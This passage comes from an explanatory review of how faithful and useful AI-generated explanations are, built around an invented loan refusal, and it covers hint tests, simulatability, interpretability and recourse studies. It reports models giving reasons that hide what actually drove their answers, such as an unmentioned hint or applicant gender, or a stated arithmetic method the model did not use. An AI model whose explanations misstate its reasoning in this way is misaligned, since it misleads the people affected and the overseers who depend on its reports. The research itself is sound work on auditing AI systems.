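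A changed answer is ambiguous too. The edited reasoning may be so unlike anything the model would write that the model behaves unpredictably. The answer can also depend more on the amount of text than on its content. Some models solve problems they would otherwise fail when researchers add filler such as a row of dots, apparently because each extra token allows more computation. A tester should therefore compare the original reasoning with filler of the same length as well as with no text.

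*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) uses a related test for explanations written after the answer. The tester makes the smallest edits that turn the explanation into an argument for a different answer, then gives the model the edited explanation and the original question in a new session. If the model switches to the new answer, the original explanation counts as faithful. This test seems too lenient, because a model that followed any explanation it was given would get a perfect score.

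### Unfaithful or merely incomplete?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that an explanation that omits a hint is not necessarily unfaithful. It may only be incomplete, because a short text cannot report everything in a large computation. They ran the hint test on three small models, which failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of the cases where it changed the answer. They then applied other tests to those failures.

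In one test, researchers replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. More than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, and 60% changed in one, so the text had affected those answers even though it never mentioned the hint. In another test, they adjusted the model's weights to make it "unlearn" one reasoning step at a time, and checked whether its answer changed. For one model, at least half of the explanations they could test contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned. This standard is lenient because one such step was enough for the whole explanation to pass.

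They also measured how much of a hint's influence passes through the reasoning text:

$$\text{direct}=\mathbb{E}\big[p(x_h,c)-p(x,c)\big],\qquad \text{indirect}=\mathbb{E}\big[p(x,c_h)-p(x,c)\big]$$

x is the original question and c is the reasoning the model wrote for it, while x_h is the question with the hint and c_h is the reasoning the model wrote after seeing the hint. The function p gives the probability of the answer in the hint, and 𝔼 is the average over all questions. Suppose the model refuses a loan with a probability of 10% when given the original application and reasoning. Adding the underwriter's note but keeping the original reasoning raises this to 30%. If the note is removed but the model is given the reasoning it wrote after seeing the note, the probability is 40%. The direct effect is then 20 percentage points and the indirect effect is 30.

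With the professor hint, all three small models showed an indirect effect on every set of questions, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that such reasoning is not just a justification added after the decision. But if the underwriter's note leads the model to write three paragraphs about job stability, and those paragraphs lead it to refuse the application, the applicant still can't learn from them why the model focused on job stability.

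The researchers' best evidence for incompleteness comes from repeated sampling. If a model omitted the hint only for lack of space, some of its other attempts should mention it. One model had nearly a 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once in 16 attempts. The other two stayed below 50%, and for two subtler kinds of hint, more attempts hardly raised the small models' chances. The researchers used a language model to judge whether a text mentioned the hint, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. The results of the dots and unlearning tests held when the researchers excluded every text containing words from the hint. A lender sends only one letter, so it hardly helps the applicant that another attempt might have disclosed the real influence.

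### Comparing mentions with effects

A tester can also change facts already in the input. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two applicants for a nursing job, a man of 54 and a woman of 26. In 100 trials it preferred the woman 74% of the time, citing age, skills and personality. When the researchers swapped only the genders, the model preferred the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations never mentioned gender in either version.

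Their method turns this comparison into a score. A second language model lists the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages, and rewrites the question with other values. The effect of concept C on question x is

$$CE(x,C)=\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{c'\in V}D_{KL}\big(P(Y\mid x_{c'})\,\|\,P(Y\mid x)\big)$$

where V is the set of alternative values, x_{c′} is the question rewritten with the value c′, and P(Y | x) gives the probability of each answer. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they are identical. The researchers then measure how often the explanations present each concept as an influence. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these rates and the effects. It is close to 1 if the model mostly cites what matters, and negative if it mostly cites what doesn't.

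This method measures how faithful explanations are overall and identifies which reasons they leave out. It has been applied to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all of which are now old. On questions designed to reveal social bias, all three models' explanations left out the influence of safety training or similar measures. On medical questions, their explanations were misleading about which evidence had affected the answers.

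Changing one concept at a time does not work for the invented loan refusal, because no single change would reverse it. A model that applied the rule perfectly would show an effect of zero for all three facts. The correlation would then be undefined, so even a completely accurate explanation could not be scored.

### Predicting related decisions

*Simulatability* is how well an explanation helps an observer predict the model's outputs on other inputs. Someone who knows why a lender refused one applicant should be better at guessing what it will do with a similar one. Mayne and colleagues built their test on this idea. A predictor sees a question, the model's answer and a related question, and guesses how the model will answer the related question. It then guesses again with the model's explanation in front of it. The score, called normalized simulatability gain (NSG), is

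$$NSG=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

where A is the share of correct guesses with or without the explanation. A score of 1 means that the explanation allowed perfect prediction, 0 means that it made no difference, and a negative score means that it made the guesses worse.

In the loan example, replacing one or two of the refused applicant's facts with those of the accepted applicant gives six related applications. Suppose that a predictor without an explanation always guesses refusal, and that a predictor with an explanation treats the stated reason as the only one. Wrong guesses are in bold:

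| Facts replaced | Lender's decision | No explanation | Letter citing only debt | Letter citing only short tenure with low income | Letter citing both grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| debt | refuse | refuse | **accept** | refuse | refuse |
| tenure | refuse | refuse | refuse | **accept** | refuse |
| income | refuse | refuse | refuse | **accept** | refuse |
| debt and tenure | accept | **refuse** | accept | accept | accept |
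| debt and income | accept | **refuse** | accept | accept | accept |
| tenure and income | refuse | refuse | refuse | **accept** | refuse |
| Correct | | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| NSG | | | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

For the letter that cites only the debt, the calculation is (5/6 − 4/6) / (1 − 4/6) = 0.5. The letter that cites only tenure and income is true, but it scores −0.5 because it leads the predictor to overlook the debt. A false letter citing the applicant's postcode would score 0, since the postcode is the same in all six applications and the predictor would keep guessing refusal. A false explanation can therefore outscore a true one, because the test measures how well explanations help the predictor. The low score for the tenure and income letter is still informative, because an applicant who relied on that letter would make the same mistakes as the predictor.

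Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions. The questions came from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. In most datasets, the related question used another real record that differed in at most two facts, so the test could detect some of the combinations that Matton and colleagues' method misses. Five language models, four of them among the 18, served as predictors.

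Explanations improved predictions for every model. With GPT-5.2, average accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.05%, a gain of 9.55 points out of a possible 27.5, or an NSG of about 35%. Across the 18 models, the score ranged from 11% to 37%. It reached 43% on a diabetes dataset but only 6% on moral dilemmas, where some small models' explanations made the predictions worse. Randomness in the models' answers accounts for only part of the shortfall. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have scored 78%, compared with 36% for predictions made with the explanations.

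Explanations misled all five predictors at once about 15% of the time for the weakest model and 6–9% of the time for the leading commercial ones. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car run over four men instead of swerving into four women, citing the principle of "not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve. When models predicted people's income, misleading explanations were more common if the related case differed in education or occupation, but not if it differed in sex, race or age. This suggests that the models often struggled to describe how they used the relevant facts, and were not mainly hiding bias.

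The positive scores might not come from self-knowledge, since any sensible explanation could help a predictor. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored higher in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have privileged access to their own reasoning, but Karvonen and colleagues did not find such access. The substitutes still achieved roughly nine-tenths of the original scores. For GPT-5 models, the NSG was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with another model's. A model with no access to the computation it was explaining could therefore provide most of the benefit. The substitutes may well have been largely accurate, since different models can rely on similar facts, but a good score is weak evidence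 that a model has reported its own computation.

The size of the gain also depends on the predictor. The explanations raised the accuracy of the two strongest predictors by about 5 percentage points and that of the other three by 11 or 12. Without an explanation, all five predicted too often that a small change in the facts would change the answer, and the explanations reduced this error. Some of the gain may therefore come from making the predictors less likely to expect a change.

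### Small edits and repeated runs

Another test assumes that a model treats similar inputs in similar ways, so its reasons should not change when someone corrects a typing error. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied this test to attributions to single words in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*. They removed each word of a text in turn and treated the word whose removal most reduced the model's confidence as the main reason. They then introduced typing errors, deleted or shuffled words, substituted synonyms, or translated the text into German and back. The *flip rate* is the share of texts whose main reason changes.

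Two older classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, had an average flip rate of 47%. Four language models of the kind behind chatbots averaged 12.5%, and the largest, with 70 billion weights, had 8.3%. The gap remained when the researchers counted only the texts whose predicted label stayed the same, so changed answers don't fully explain it. Synonyms and translation rarely affected any of the models. The results concern scores for words, and written reasons might behave differently.

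Reasons can easily be stable without being faithful. A lender that gave "insufficient income" as the reason for every refusal would have a flip rate of zero. Faithful reasons can also change abruptly between nearly identical applications. If the refused applicant's debt were €19,900 instead of €20,100, the lender would still refuse because of tenure and income, but debt would no longer be a reason.

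Because language models are partly random, their written explanations can also change when nobody edits anything. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) therefore argues that a single run should not count as definitive evidence about faithfulness. This is a particular problem for the hint test. If a model approves an application in 70% of runs without the underwriter's note, a refusal in one run with the note may be chance. A tester needs many runs with the note and many without it to tell whether the note affects the decision.

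### Looking inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's activations can check a stated step more directly. Barez and colleagues describe work by Lindsey and others on how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model combined several internal processes, including one that worked like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. The researchers also gave a model a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a calculation that ended in 4, but the internal trace showed that it had worked backwards from the hint to choose an intermediate value.

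Researchers can test a stated reason by finding the activity in the model associated with it, changing or removing that activity, and seeing whether the answer changes. If it does, the stated step contributed to the answer. Barez and colleagues call such reasoning *causal*, and treat this as a weaker standard than faithfulness because the text may omit other important steps.

Even this standard is hard to apply. A network spreads its computation over many components, so a change meant for one idea can disturb others. The most precise methods need a great deal of computation on large models, and those that need less often show only that certain information is present. For example, Zaman and Srivastava found traces of words such as "professor" inside small models whose stated reasoning never mentioned a professor. The traces tended to appear where the model began a new step or wrote "however".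 This suggests the hint shaped the reasoning, but only the separate measurement of indirect effects showed that it changed the answer. Those who deploy closed models usually can't use any of these methods.

### Should a chain of thought count as an explanation?

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not a sufficient explanation unless someone has verified it, and they think many researchers overlook this. They used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought and found that 21.7% relied on the text as an account of what the model had computed. The share was 14 of 35 papers in medicine and 3 of 13 in law and finance.

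Barez and colleagues think that a model's stated reasons can fail to match its computation even when it is trained carefully. A language model carries out many processes in parallel, but a text describes one step at a time, so if several processes contribute to a refusal, a short explanation will probably leave some of them out. Barez and colleagues require four things of a faithful chain of thought: its steps must matter, the conclusion must depend on them, the text must include every critical cause, and the reasoning must be sound. The last requirement seems misplaced. If a model refuses a loan because of an arithmetic error, a faithful account should contain the error. The paper itself says that soundness is not strictly required, though it also lists soundness among the jointly necessary conditions.

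Their opponents argue, among other things, that an explanation can be useful without describing how the model reached its answer. A doctor can check a diagnosis against the textbook reasons a model gives, even if the model reached it by recognising a similar case from its training data. Such an explanation helps a reader judge whether the answer is right, but it doesn't help an applicant who wants to know what caused a refusal.

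On hard problems a model needs its written steps, so the text is part of the computation. Barez and colleagues accept that this can happen and want researchers to judge faithfulness task by task. Loan decisions are a bad case for trusting the text, because many are easy enough for a model to make without writing anything down.

A more general objection is that people rationalise too, and nobody requires brain scans to verify their reasons. Barez and colleagues reply that in important matters others can check people's accounts against documents and other evidence, whereas users often accept a chain of thought without checking it. They add that inspecting a model's internal activity raises none of the legal and moral objections to inspecting a person's thoughts.

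The two camps disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all chains of thought are faithful, and Barez and colleagues accept that a validated chain of thought can be part of an explanation. They mainly disagree about how much weight to give an omission. For a refused applicant, that depends on what is omitted. A letter can reasonably leave out a minor factor, but it is misleading if it leaves out the note that turned an approval into a refusal, whether researchers call it unfaithful or incomplete. American lenders are not allowed to omit a principal reason in any case. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations are informative on average, but 6–9% of the leading models' explanations mislead every predictor, so a deployer has no good reason to send them out untested.

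### Consistency and faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that most tests of this kind measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because they only compare some of a model's outputs with others. A test based on outputs could not distinguish two models that give the same decisions and explanations but compute them differently. For example, one model might apply a debt limit, while the other recognises phrases that happen to accompany large debts.

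Some tests avoid part of this objection. Unlearning a reasoning step changes the model's weights, and the methods described two subsections back intervene on its activations. Parcalabescu and Frank proposed comparing how much each part of the input contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the explanation. A match would be reassuring, but Mayne and colleagues note that the test assumes these contributions should match when an explanation is faithful.

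Another reply is that consistency is worth having for its own sake. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be self-consistent, treats several faithfulness tests as forms of self-consistency and proposes using them as training goals. If a model says that debt decided a case, developers would change the debt and reward the model when its behaviour matches the claim. This could produce better explanations, but the test would then be weaker evidence of faithfulness. Zaman and Srivastava worry that rewarding models for mentioning hints will teach them to do so without improving how they report other influences. An auditor would therefore need tests that were not used in training.

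An applicant mostly needs the stated reason to remain consistent with the model's decisions when the facts change in realistic ways. If the model behaves in every relevant case as though debt above €20,000 is a ground for refusal, the applicant can act on that reason, whatever the model computes internally. But the reason may not hold in cases nobody tested. For example, a model that only recognises phrases about debt might refuse someone who writes that they have just paid off a large loan.

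### Checking one letter

Most of these scores are averages over many cases. Suppose a lender picks 300 refusals at random, tests the explanation for each and finds no failures. The lender can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its explanations would fail the same test, because if the true rate were 1%, 300 passes in a row would happen only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). But the lender can't tell from this result which explanations would fail, and the estimate holds only while the model and the kinds of applicant stay the same.

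A lender can also test a particular letter by rerunning the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg describe two measures for highlighted passages that also apply to loans. *Sufficiency* is whether the stated reasons alone produce the decision. *Comprehensiveness* is whether the decision changes when those reasons are removed. Suppose the letter cites only the debt. The lender first keeps the debt at €25,000 and replaces tenure and income with the accepted applicant's figures. The application is still refused, so the debt is sufficient. The lender then restores the original tenure and income and changes the debt to €10,000. The application is refused again, so the letter is not comprehensive and has left something out.

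A letter that lists debt, tenure and income passes both checks. A letter that added the postcode, or listed every fact in the file, would also pass. The lender therefore also has to check that each stated fact can affect the decision. With three facts and one alternative value for each, it can try all eight combinations. With 20 facts there are more than a million, and a language model may need several runs for each one because its answers vary. An application written as free text has no fixed list of facts, so the lender has to choose which changes to try and will miss the influence of anything it did not think to change.

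## Whether people can understand and use the reasons they are given

A letter can state exactly why a lender refused a loan and still be no use to the applicant. Laws ask for explanations that are meaningful, clear or intelligible, but nobody can measure such words directly. Researchers can measure what a reader is able to do after reading the explanation:

| Ability | How to test it on the refused applicant |
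|---|---|
| Restating the reason | The applicant can say that the debt was enough for a refusal, and that the short time in the job and the low income together were also enough. |
| Predicting the next output | The applicant correctly guesses how the lender would treat someone with the same job and income but only €10,000 of debt. |
| Noticing an error | The applicant spots that the lender has the wrong figure for the debt. |
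| Contesting the decision | The applicant sends evidence that gives the lender grounds to reverse the refusal. |
| Changing the outcome | The applicant picks changes that lead to approval when the lender reruns the decision. |

An explanation can improve one of these abilities and harm another, and readers' opinions of an explanation don't reliably indicate how it affects any of them.

### Restating and predicting

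The simplest way to test whether people understand a reason is to have them explain it in their own words and then grade their explanations. But *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers often just ask people to rate their trust, confidence or understanding. Researchers cannot use these ratings to identify people who misunderstood the reason but are confident that they understood it.

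Ratings can still show which explanations people find hard to follow. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people judged loan applications with an AI system's help. Those who received counterfactual explanations reported understanding them less well than those who received explanations based on the applicant's features (p = 0.015). This is a slight reason for caution about counterfactuals, the one format that the CJEU has suggested might be enough. However, the participants acted as loan officers, who have less use than applicants for a list of changes that would alter the decision.

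In 2021 Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others published experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple pricing model. The model used either two facts about an apartment or eight, and some people could see its formula while others saw only its estimates. People who saw the two-fact formula were better at predicting the model's estimates, but they did not follow those estimates more closely. People who could see a formula were also worse at noticing when the model had made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much to look at.

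### Noticing a wrong output

A loan officer who receives a recommendation with reasons should be able to reject it when it is wrong. Early results were discouraging. In 2021, Bansal and others had people classify reviews and answer law-school admission test questions with AI help, and found that explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. Researchers call accepting an AI's wrong answers *over-reliance*.

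Newer experiments use explanations written by language models, and the results depend on the task. Cohen and colleagues first gave 27 people visual puzzles that involved working out the missing part of a pattern. People were right 37.0% of the time alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. When they also saw an explanation, their accuracy was about the same, at 48.8%, but their confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale. In a second experiment with 100 people and similar puzzles, none of the explanations improved accuracy significantly over the AI's answer alone.

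Their third experiment had a different result. Eighty people answered law-school admission questions with help from ChatGPT-5, on questions chosen so that the AI was right 60% of the time. People who saw only the AI's answer scored 48.5%, while those who also saw its explanation scored 72.5%. When the AI was wrong, people with the explanation found the right answer 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for those without it. The effect was large (a Cliff's delta of at least 0.70, where 1 would mean that everyone with the explanation outscored everyone without it). Explanations written by human experts raised the score only to 55.5%.

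The difference may be because people could check the explanation of a law-school question against the question itself. A careful reader can see when an argument misreads the text. A description of a visual pattern is harder to check, and a loan officer can't check most statements about what a model computed. The officer can compare a stated debt with the bank statement, but can't tell from the letter whether the debt was the reason for the decision. Each group in the third experiment had only 20 people, so the exact size of the benefit is uncertain.

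Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, deliberately chose questions that people could not check. They showed 125 people difficult science and mathematics problems with answers from the language model DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong, and paid a bonus for each correct judgement. There were five groups:

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall | Rated the explanation helpful |
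|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | – |
| The model's reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| A summary of that text | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 64.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 72.4% |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't fully support their conclusion that reasoning texts and one-sided arguments are persuasive but not informative. People given no explanation had the lowest accuracy, and the answers they accepted were wrong most often. The reasoning text helped people accept more right answers without making them accept more wrong ones. Showing arguments both for and against an answer looks most promising, since people who saw them accepted the fewest wrong answers. But each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a gap of 7 percentage points could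 easily be due to chance.

Showing people the evidence may work better than giving them arguments. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers against a document. They worked faster when a tool retrieved the relevant passages than when they had the full document, with comparable quality. They also worked fast with a language model's explanations, but they relied on the AI too much and became less accurate. A lender could likewise show its officer the bank statement beside the stated debt. The officer would still have to look at it, and Sun notes that few people inspect the evidence behind the sources they receive.

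### Empty explanations that satisfy readers

The last column of the table is the most worrying for a law that requires reasons. People rated the one-sided arguments the most helpful for understanding how DeepSeek-R1 had reached its answers, well ahead of the reasoning text that DeepSeek-R1 had produced. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote those arguments after DeepSeek-R1 had answered, so any match with how DeepSeek-R1 reached its answers would be a coincidence.

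People were also less careful when they liked an explanation. They accepted 86.7% of the answers when they rated the reasoning text as helpful. They judged 55.8% of those answers correctly, compared with 66.7% when they rated the text as unhelpful. Palod and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment by Sharma and others, in which people who saw one explanation at a time trusted answers with unfaithful explanations as much as answers with genuine ones.

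A lender that surveyed its customers about its refusal letters could get excellent results even if the reasons in the letters had nothing to do with its decisions.

### Contesting a decision

In *Credit where credit is due*, published in February 2025, the FCA, the UK's financial regulator, tested whether British consumers could find grounds for a complaint about credit decisions made with an algorithm's help. Participants saw the decisions with different kinds of explanation and judged whether each decision was mistaken. Some mistakes came from wrong data about the applicant, and others from a flaw in the algorithm's logic.

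A list of the data the algorithm had used made it harder for people to spot wrong data but helped them challenge flawed logic, according to *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions*, a summary by the Australian finance industry body AFIA. This is awkward for regulators, because showing people their data seems the obvious way to let them correct it. A wrong entry may be easy to miss in a long list, much as the visible formula seems to have distracted people from the odd apartments. Participants also felt more confident about disagreeing with the algorithm, as the law firm Lewis Silkin reports in *FCA publishes research note on role of AI in credit decisions* (2025), but that would not help them correct errors they had missed.

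An applicant who spots a mistake in a decision also needs evidence to contest it, and someone at the lender must be willing to change the result. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that if a loan officer made the final decision, the applicant must also find out how the officer used the system's recommendation. The paper adds that information other than explanations can be useful. An applicant who learns that the model's prediction was very uncertain has a better argument for a review, even without knowing which facts made it uncertain.

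### Changing the outcome

Much of the research on recourse assumes that a counterfactual explanation is the best way to help someone succeed next time. *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) tested this assumption in three experiments with about 100 people each. Participants acted as career counsellors for fictional students whose internship applications had failed. Each student had ratings in four skills, and a hidden formula added these up to decide who got the internship. The counsellor read the rejection letter and chose courses for the student to take before reapplying. The students were short of money, so counsellors earned a larger bonus for plans that worked quickly.

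In the first experiment, the letter contained either a counterfactual (one set of ratings that would have succeeded) or a ranked list of the three most important skills, much like the principal reasons in an American refusal letter. Plans succeeded about equally often with counterfactuals (78.5%) and ranked lists (77.2%), but they differed in how long they took. In some cases, the courses that matched the counterfactual took three semesters, although another combination would have worked in two. In those cases, successful plans took an average of 2.90 semesters with counterfactuals and 2.47 with ranked lists, a large effect (r = 0.61). Most people given the counterfactual had followed it. When the counterfactual suited the timetable, it led to slightly faster plans than the list did.

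Even so, 74% of participants preferred the counterfactuals, which they found more specific. In the second experiment, 76% preferred bars, which showed how much each skill mattered, to the plain ranking. But the bars did not raise the success rate, and they led to slightly slower plans when the timetable was awkward.

The third experiment offered two counterfactuals side by side. The success rate was 88.1%, against 72.3% for the ranked list, although the plans were again slower when neither suggestion suited the timetable. Offering the refused loan applicant both options, more time in the job or a higher income, would therefore probably help more than choosing one for them.

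Suggesting the smallest possible change may also matter less than researchers have assumed. In *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse* (2024), people were most likely to act on the very smallest changes, but beyond those, the size of a change did not affect their willingness to accept it.

Real applicants who are refused can often improve in one respect without getting closer to success. The internship experiments avoided this problem because the formula added up the student's skills, so an improvement in any of them helped.

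### A true reason that leads to a second refusal

Suppose the lender's letter cites only the applicant's debt of €25,000. The applicant borrows from relatives to clear the whole debt and applies again the next month. The lender refuses again on its other ground, the applicant's short time in the job and low income. The letter was true, but the applicant put a great deal of effort into acting on it for nothing.

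Arunkumar calls the missing property *recourse validity*. An explanation has it if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision while everything else stays the same. The person must also still be asking for the same thing, since telling a student to apply for a different grant does not help them get this one. In symbols, an explanation e of a refusal is valid when

$$RV(e)=1 \iff \text{there is a } y \text{ with } D(y)=\text{allow and } y_f=x_f \text{ for every fact } f\notin\Delta$$

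Here x is the real application, y is an altered one, D is the decision rule, and Δ is the set of cited facts that the person may change without asking for something else. If the letter cites only the debt, every permitted y still has the short time in the job and the low income, so the lender refuses them all and RV is 0. A letter that cites only time in the job and income also scores 0, because the debt remains. A letter that cites debt and time in the job scores 1.

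Arunkumar turned seven real sets of rules into programs and went through every possible combination of facts. Four control access to computer systems and three decide who receives American public benefits:

| Rules | What they decide | Refusals with two or more reasons | Of these, no single reason is enough to act on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar document-cloud | who may use a shared document | 1,900 of 4,504 | 95% |
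| Cedar github-model | who may act on a software project | 16 of 336 | 0% |
| Gatekeeper allowed repositories | whether software comes from an approved source | 192 of 448 | 100% |
| Gatekeeper privileged containers | whether software may run with special powers | 56 of 276 | 100% |
| SNAP | food assistance | 2,176 of 3,108 | 95% |
| Title IV | student aid | 3,246 of 3,428 | 99.8% |
| HUD | public housing | 2,204 of 2,292 | 100% |

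The exception is the software project, where all the reasons for a refusal include the same fact about the person's role, so changing the role can remove them all. The counts show that the loan example is not an isolated case, but not how many real applicants have several reasons against them, because they treat every combination of facts as equally likely and simplify the regulations.

Arunkumar then gave 20 language models the rules, an application and the decision, and asked each to explain the decision in two to four sentences. Eleven were open-weight models with 8 to 21 billion weights, and four had 27 to 32 billion. The other five were the commercial models GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI, and Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic. When a refusal had several reasons, the smallest models gave recourse-valid explanations 23–70% of the time, the middle group 44–97%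 and the commercial models 92–99%.

### Why checking for truth misses the problem

An auditor would naturally check whether the stated reasons are true. Arunkumar measured how often such a check would score an explanation that works above one that doesn't, where 50% is chance. For the smaller models, checking whether the explanation named a rule that applied scored the working explanation higher 93% of the time when the refusal had a single reason. When refusals had several reasons, the figure across all 20 models was 49%.

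A single true reason is enough to act on when a refusal has only one reason. When there are several separate reasons, as in the loan example, the letter has to mention something from each, and checking whether the letter is true does not test for this. Among explanations that named at least one complete and true reason, a person who acted on the explanation would still have been refused in 37% of cases. The share was 79% for the small model Gemma-3-12B.

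Language models acting as judges had the same weakness. GPT-6 Luna rated 84% of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness, but its ratings were only slightly better than chance (62%) at identifying the explanations that worked. The figure rose to 97% when Arunkumar asked the model whether the request would succeed if the person changed exactly the facts named in the explanation. A weaker judge, Qwen3.8-27B, reached only 67% on the same question, so a lender would have to test its judge first. For a loan model, rerunning the decision with those facts changed is simpler and more reliable.

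Two things improved the explanations. One was letting models reason before they answered, which raised four open-weight models from between 40% and 77% to between 89% and 99%. The other was adding a sentence that asked for every rule behind the refusal. This raised the 14 open-weight models that had scored below 90% by between 14 and 61 percentage points. The commercial models had little room to improve and gained at most 5 points. Neither remedy was complete when there were many reasons:

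| Average share of recourse-valid explanations | Two reasons | Three reasons | Four or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight models | 59% | 33% | 12% |
| The same, asked for every rule | 90% | 71% | 43% |
| Open-weight models that reason first | 97% | 92% | 76% |
| Commercial models | 99% | 98% | 84% |

The three small models that Arunkumar tested did no better when asked to tell the person exactly what would need to change. Following their advice exactly succeeded only 17–21% of the time. This is lower than their recourse validity because an explanation can mention the right facts without suggesting the right changes. Their recourse validity was much higher, averaging 95%, when a program worked out all the reasons from the rules and the models only put them into words. A lender with a scorecard or a short rule could use this method today.

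### Short reasons and complete ones

The experiments seem to support opposite conclusions about how much information to give people. Too much information apparently made people miss errors in the apartment prices, and the official interpretation of Regulation B advises lenders that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. Arunkumar points out that if more than four independent reasons apply, a notice can follow this advice and still leave the applicant with no way to succeed. But when the small models were asked for every rule, they cited an average of 4.6 facts instead of 3.3, and for ten of the 11, a smaller share of those facts was relevant to the refusal.

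For many decisions, a complete explanation can be short. The lender could write: "To get this loan, your debt must be €20,000 or less. You also need either at least 12 months in your job or an income of at least €3,000 a month." That is shorter than many vague refusal letters, and an applicant who meets these conditions will get the loan as long as the rule and the other facts stay the same.

Another short format, the "even if" statement, shows people which changes won't work. In *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026), people compared two versions of such a statement about a loan. One said only that the bank would still have refused a much smaller loan, and the other also gave the reason. People preferred the second. The applicant in the invented loan example needed to be told: "Even if you cleared your debt, we would still have refused, because you have been in your job for 8 months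 and earn €2,400 a month."

With six or seven independent reasons, some conflict remains. The letter could begin by stating how many reasons there are and that fixing one will not be enough, then list the reasons, starting with those the applicant can change. Some applicants cannot succeed whatever they change. In Arunkumar's three benefit programmes, facts that people can't reasonably change, such as citizenship, were enough for a refusal in 45–86% of the cases with several reasons. A complete letter should tell those applicants that they cannot succeed, before they spend money addressing the other reasons.

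Arunkumar showed six language models, rather than people, either one reason for a refusal or all of them. Given one reason, the models chose changes that dealt with every ground for refusal in at most 4% of trials. Given all the reasons, they did so in 11–96% of trials, depending on the model. This improvement is to be expected, but a long list may tire or confuse people in ways that it doesn't affect a language model.

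### Whether everyone gets equally good explanations

When two equally qualified people are refused, one might get a more useful explanation than the other. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, May 2026) looked for such differences using 80 scenarios about hiring, medical triage, credit and legal judgments. Each scenario had two versions that differed only in a name or description suggesting the person's gender, race, age or religion, or a combination of these. Five language models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, received the decision and wrote an explanation for each version.

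On average, the two explanations differed by 30 words in length and by two school grades in reading difficulty. Veldanda reports significant differences on all eight measures, but this is much weaker evidence of unequal treatment than it sounds. Veldanda tested whether the *size* of the difference was above zero, regardless of which person got the longer explanation. Any two texts that aren't identical differ by some amount, so the result would have been significant even if the models had treated every group alike. Comparing explanations for two names from the same group would have shown how much they vary by chance, but Veldanda reports no such comparison.

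The results that take the direction of differences into account are more informative, but mixed. Explanations for women were 17 words longer than those for men. Muslim applicants received about 1.5 fewer distinct reasons than Christian applicants, but this comes from only eight scenarios. Explanations for racial minorities were 2 words shorter than those for white people, which was not significant. Only four of the 25 directional comparisons were significant, and chance alone would probably have produced one or two.

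Veldanda also told two of the models to ignore personal characteristics or to give everyone equally detailed explanations. Neither instruction significantly reduced the differences in length, tone or reading level. Veldanda suggests that the inequality comes from training, but the instructions would also have failed if much of the variation were random. Names also signal class and culture, and the study could not separate their effects from those of race or religion.

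No human readers rated the explanations, so even the real differences might not matter. An extra 17 words could be useful detail or padding. The same letter can also be less useful to one applicant than to another, for instance if one reads the language less well. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, use the term *epistemic fairness* to mean that all groups are equally able to understand and act on explanations. They report that no existing metric measures it. A lender could start by giving its letters to people from each group and counting how many pick a change that would get the loan approved.

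## How a requirement can be written so that compliance can be tested

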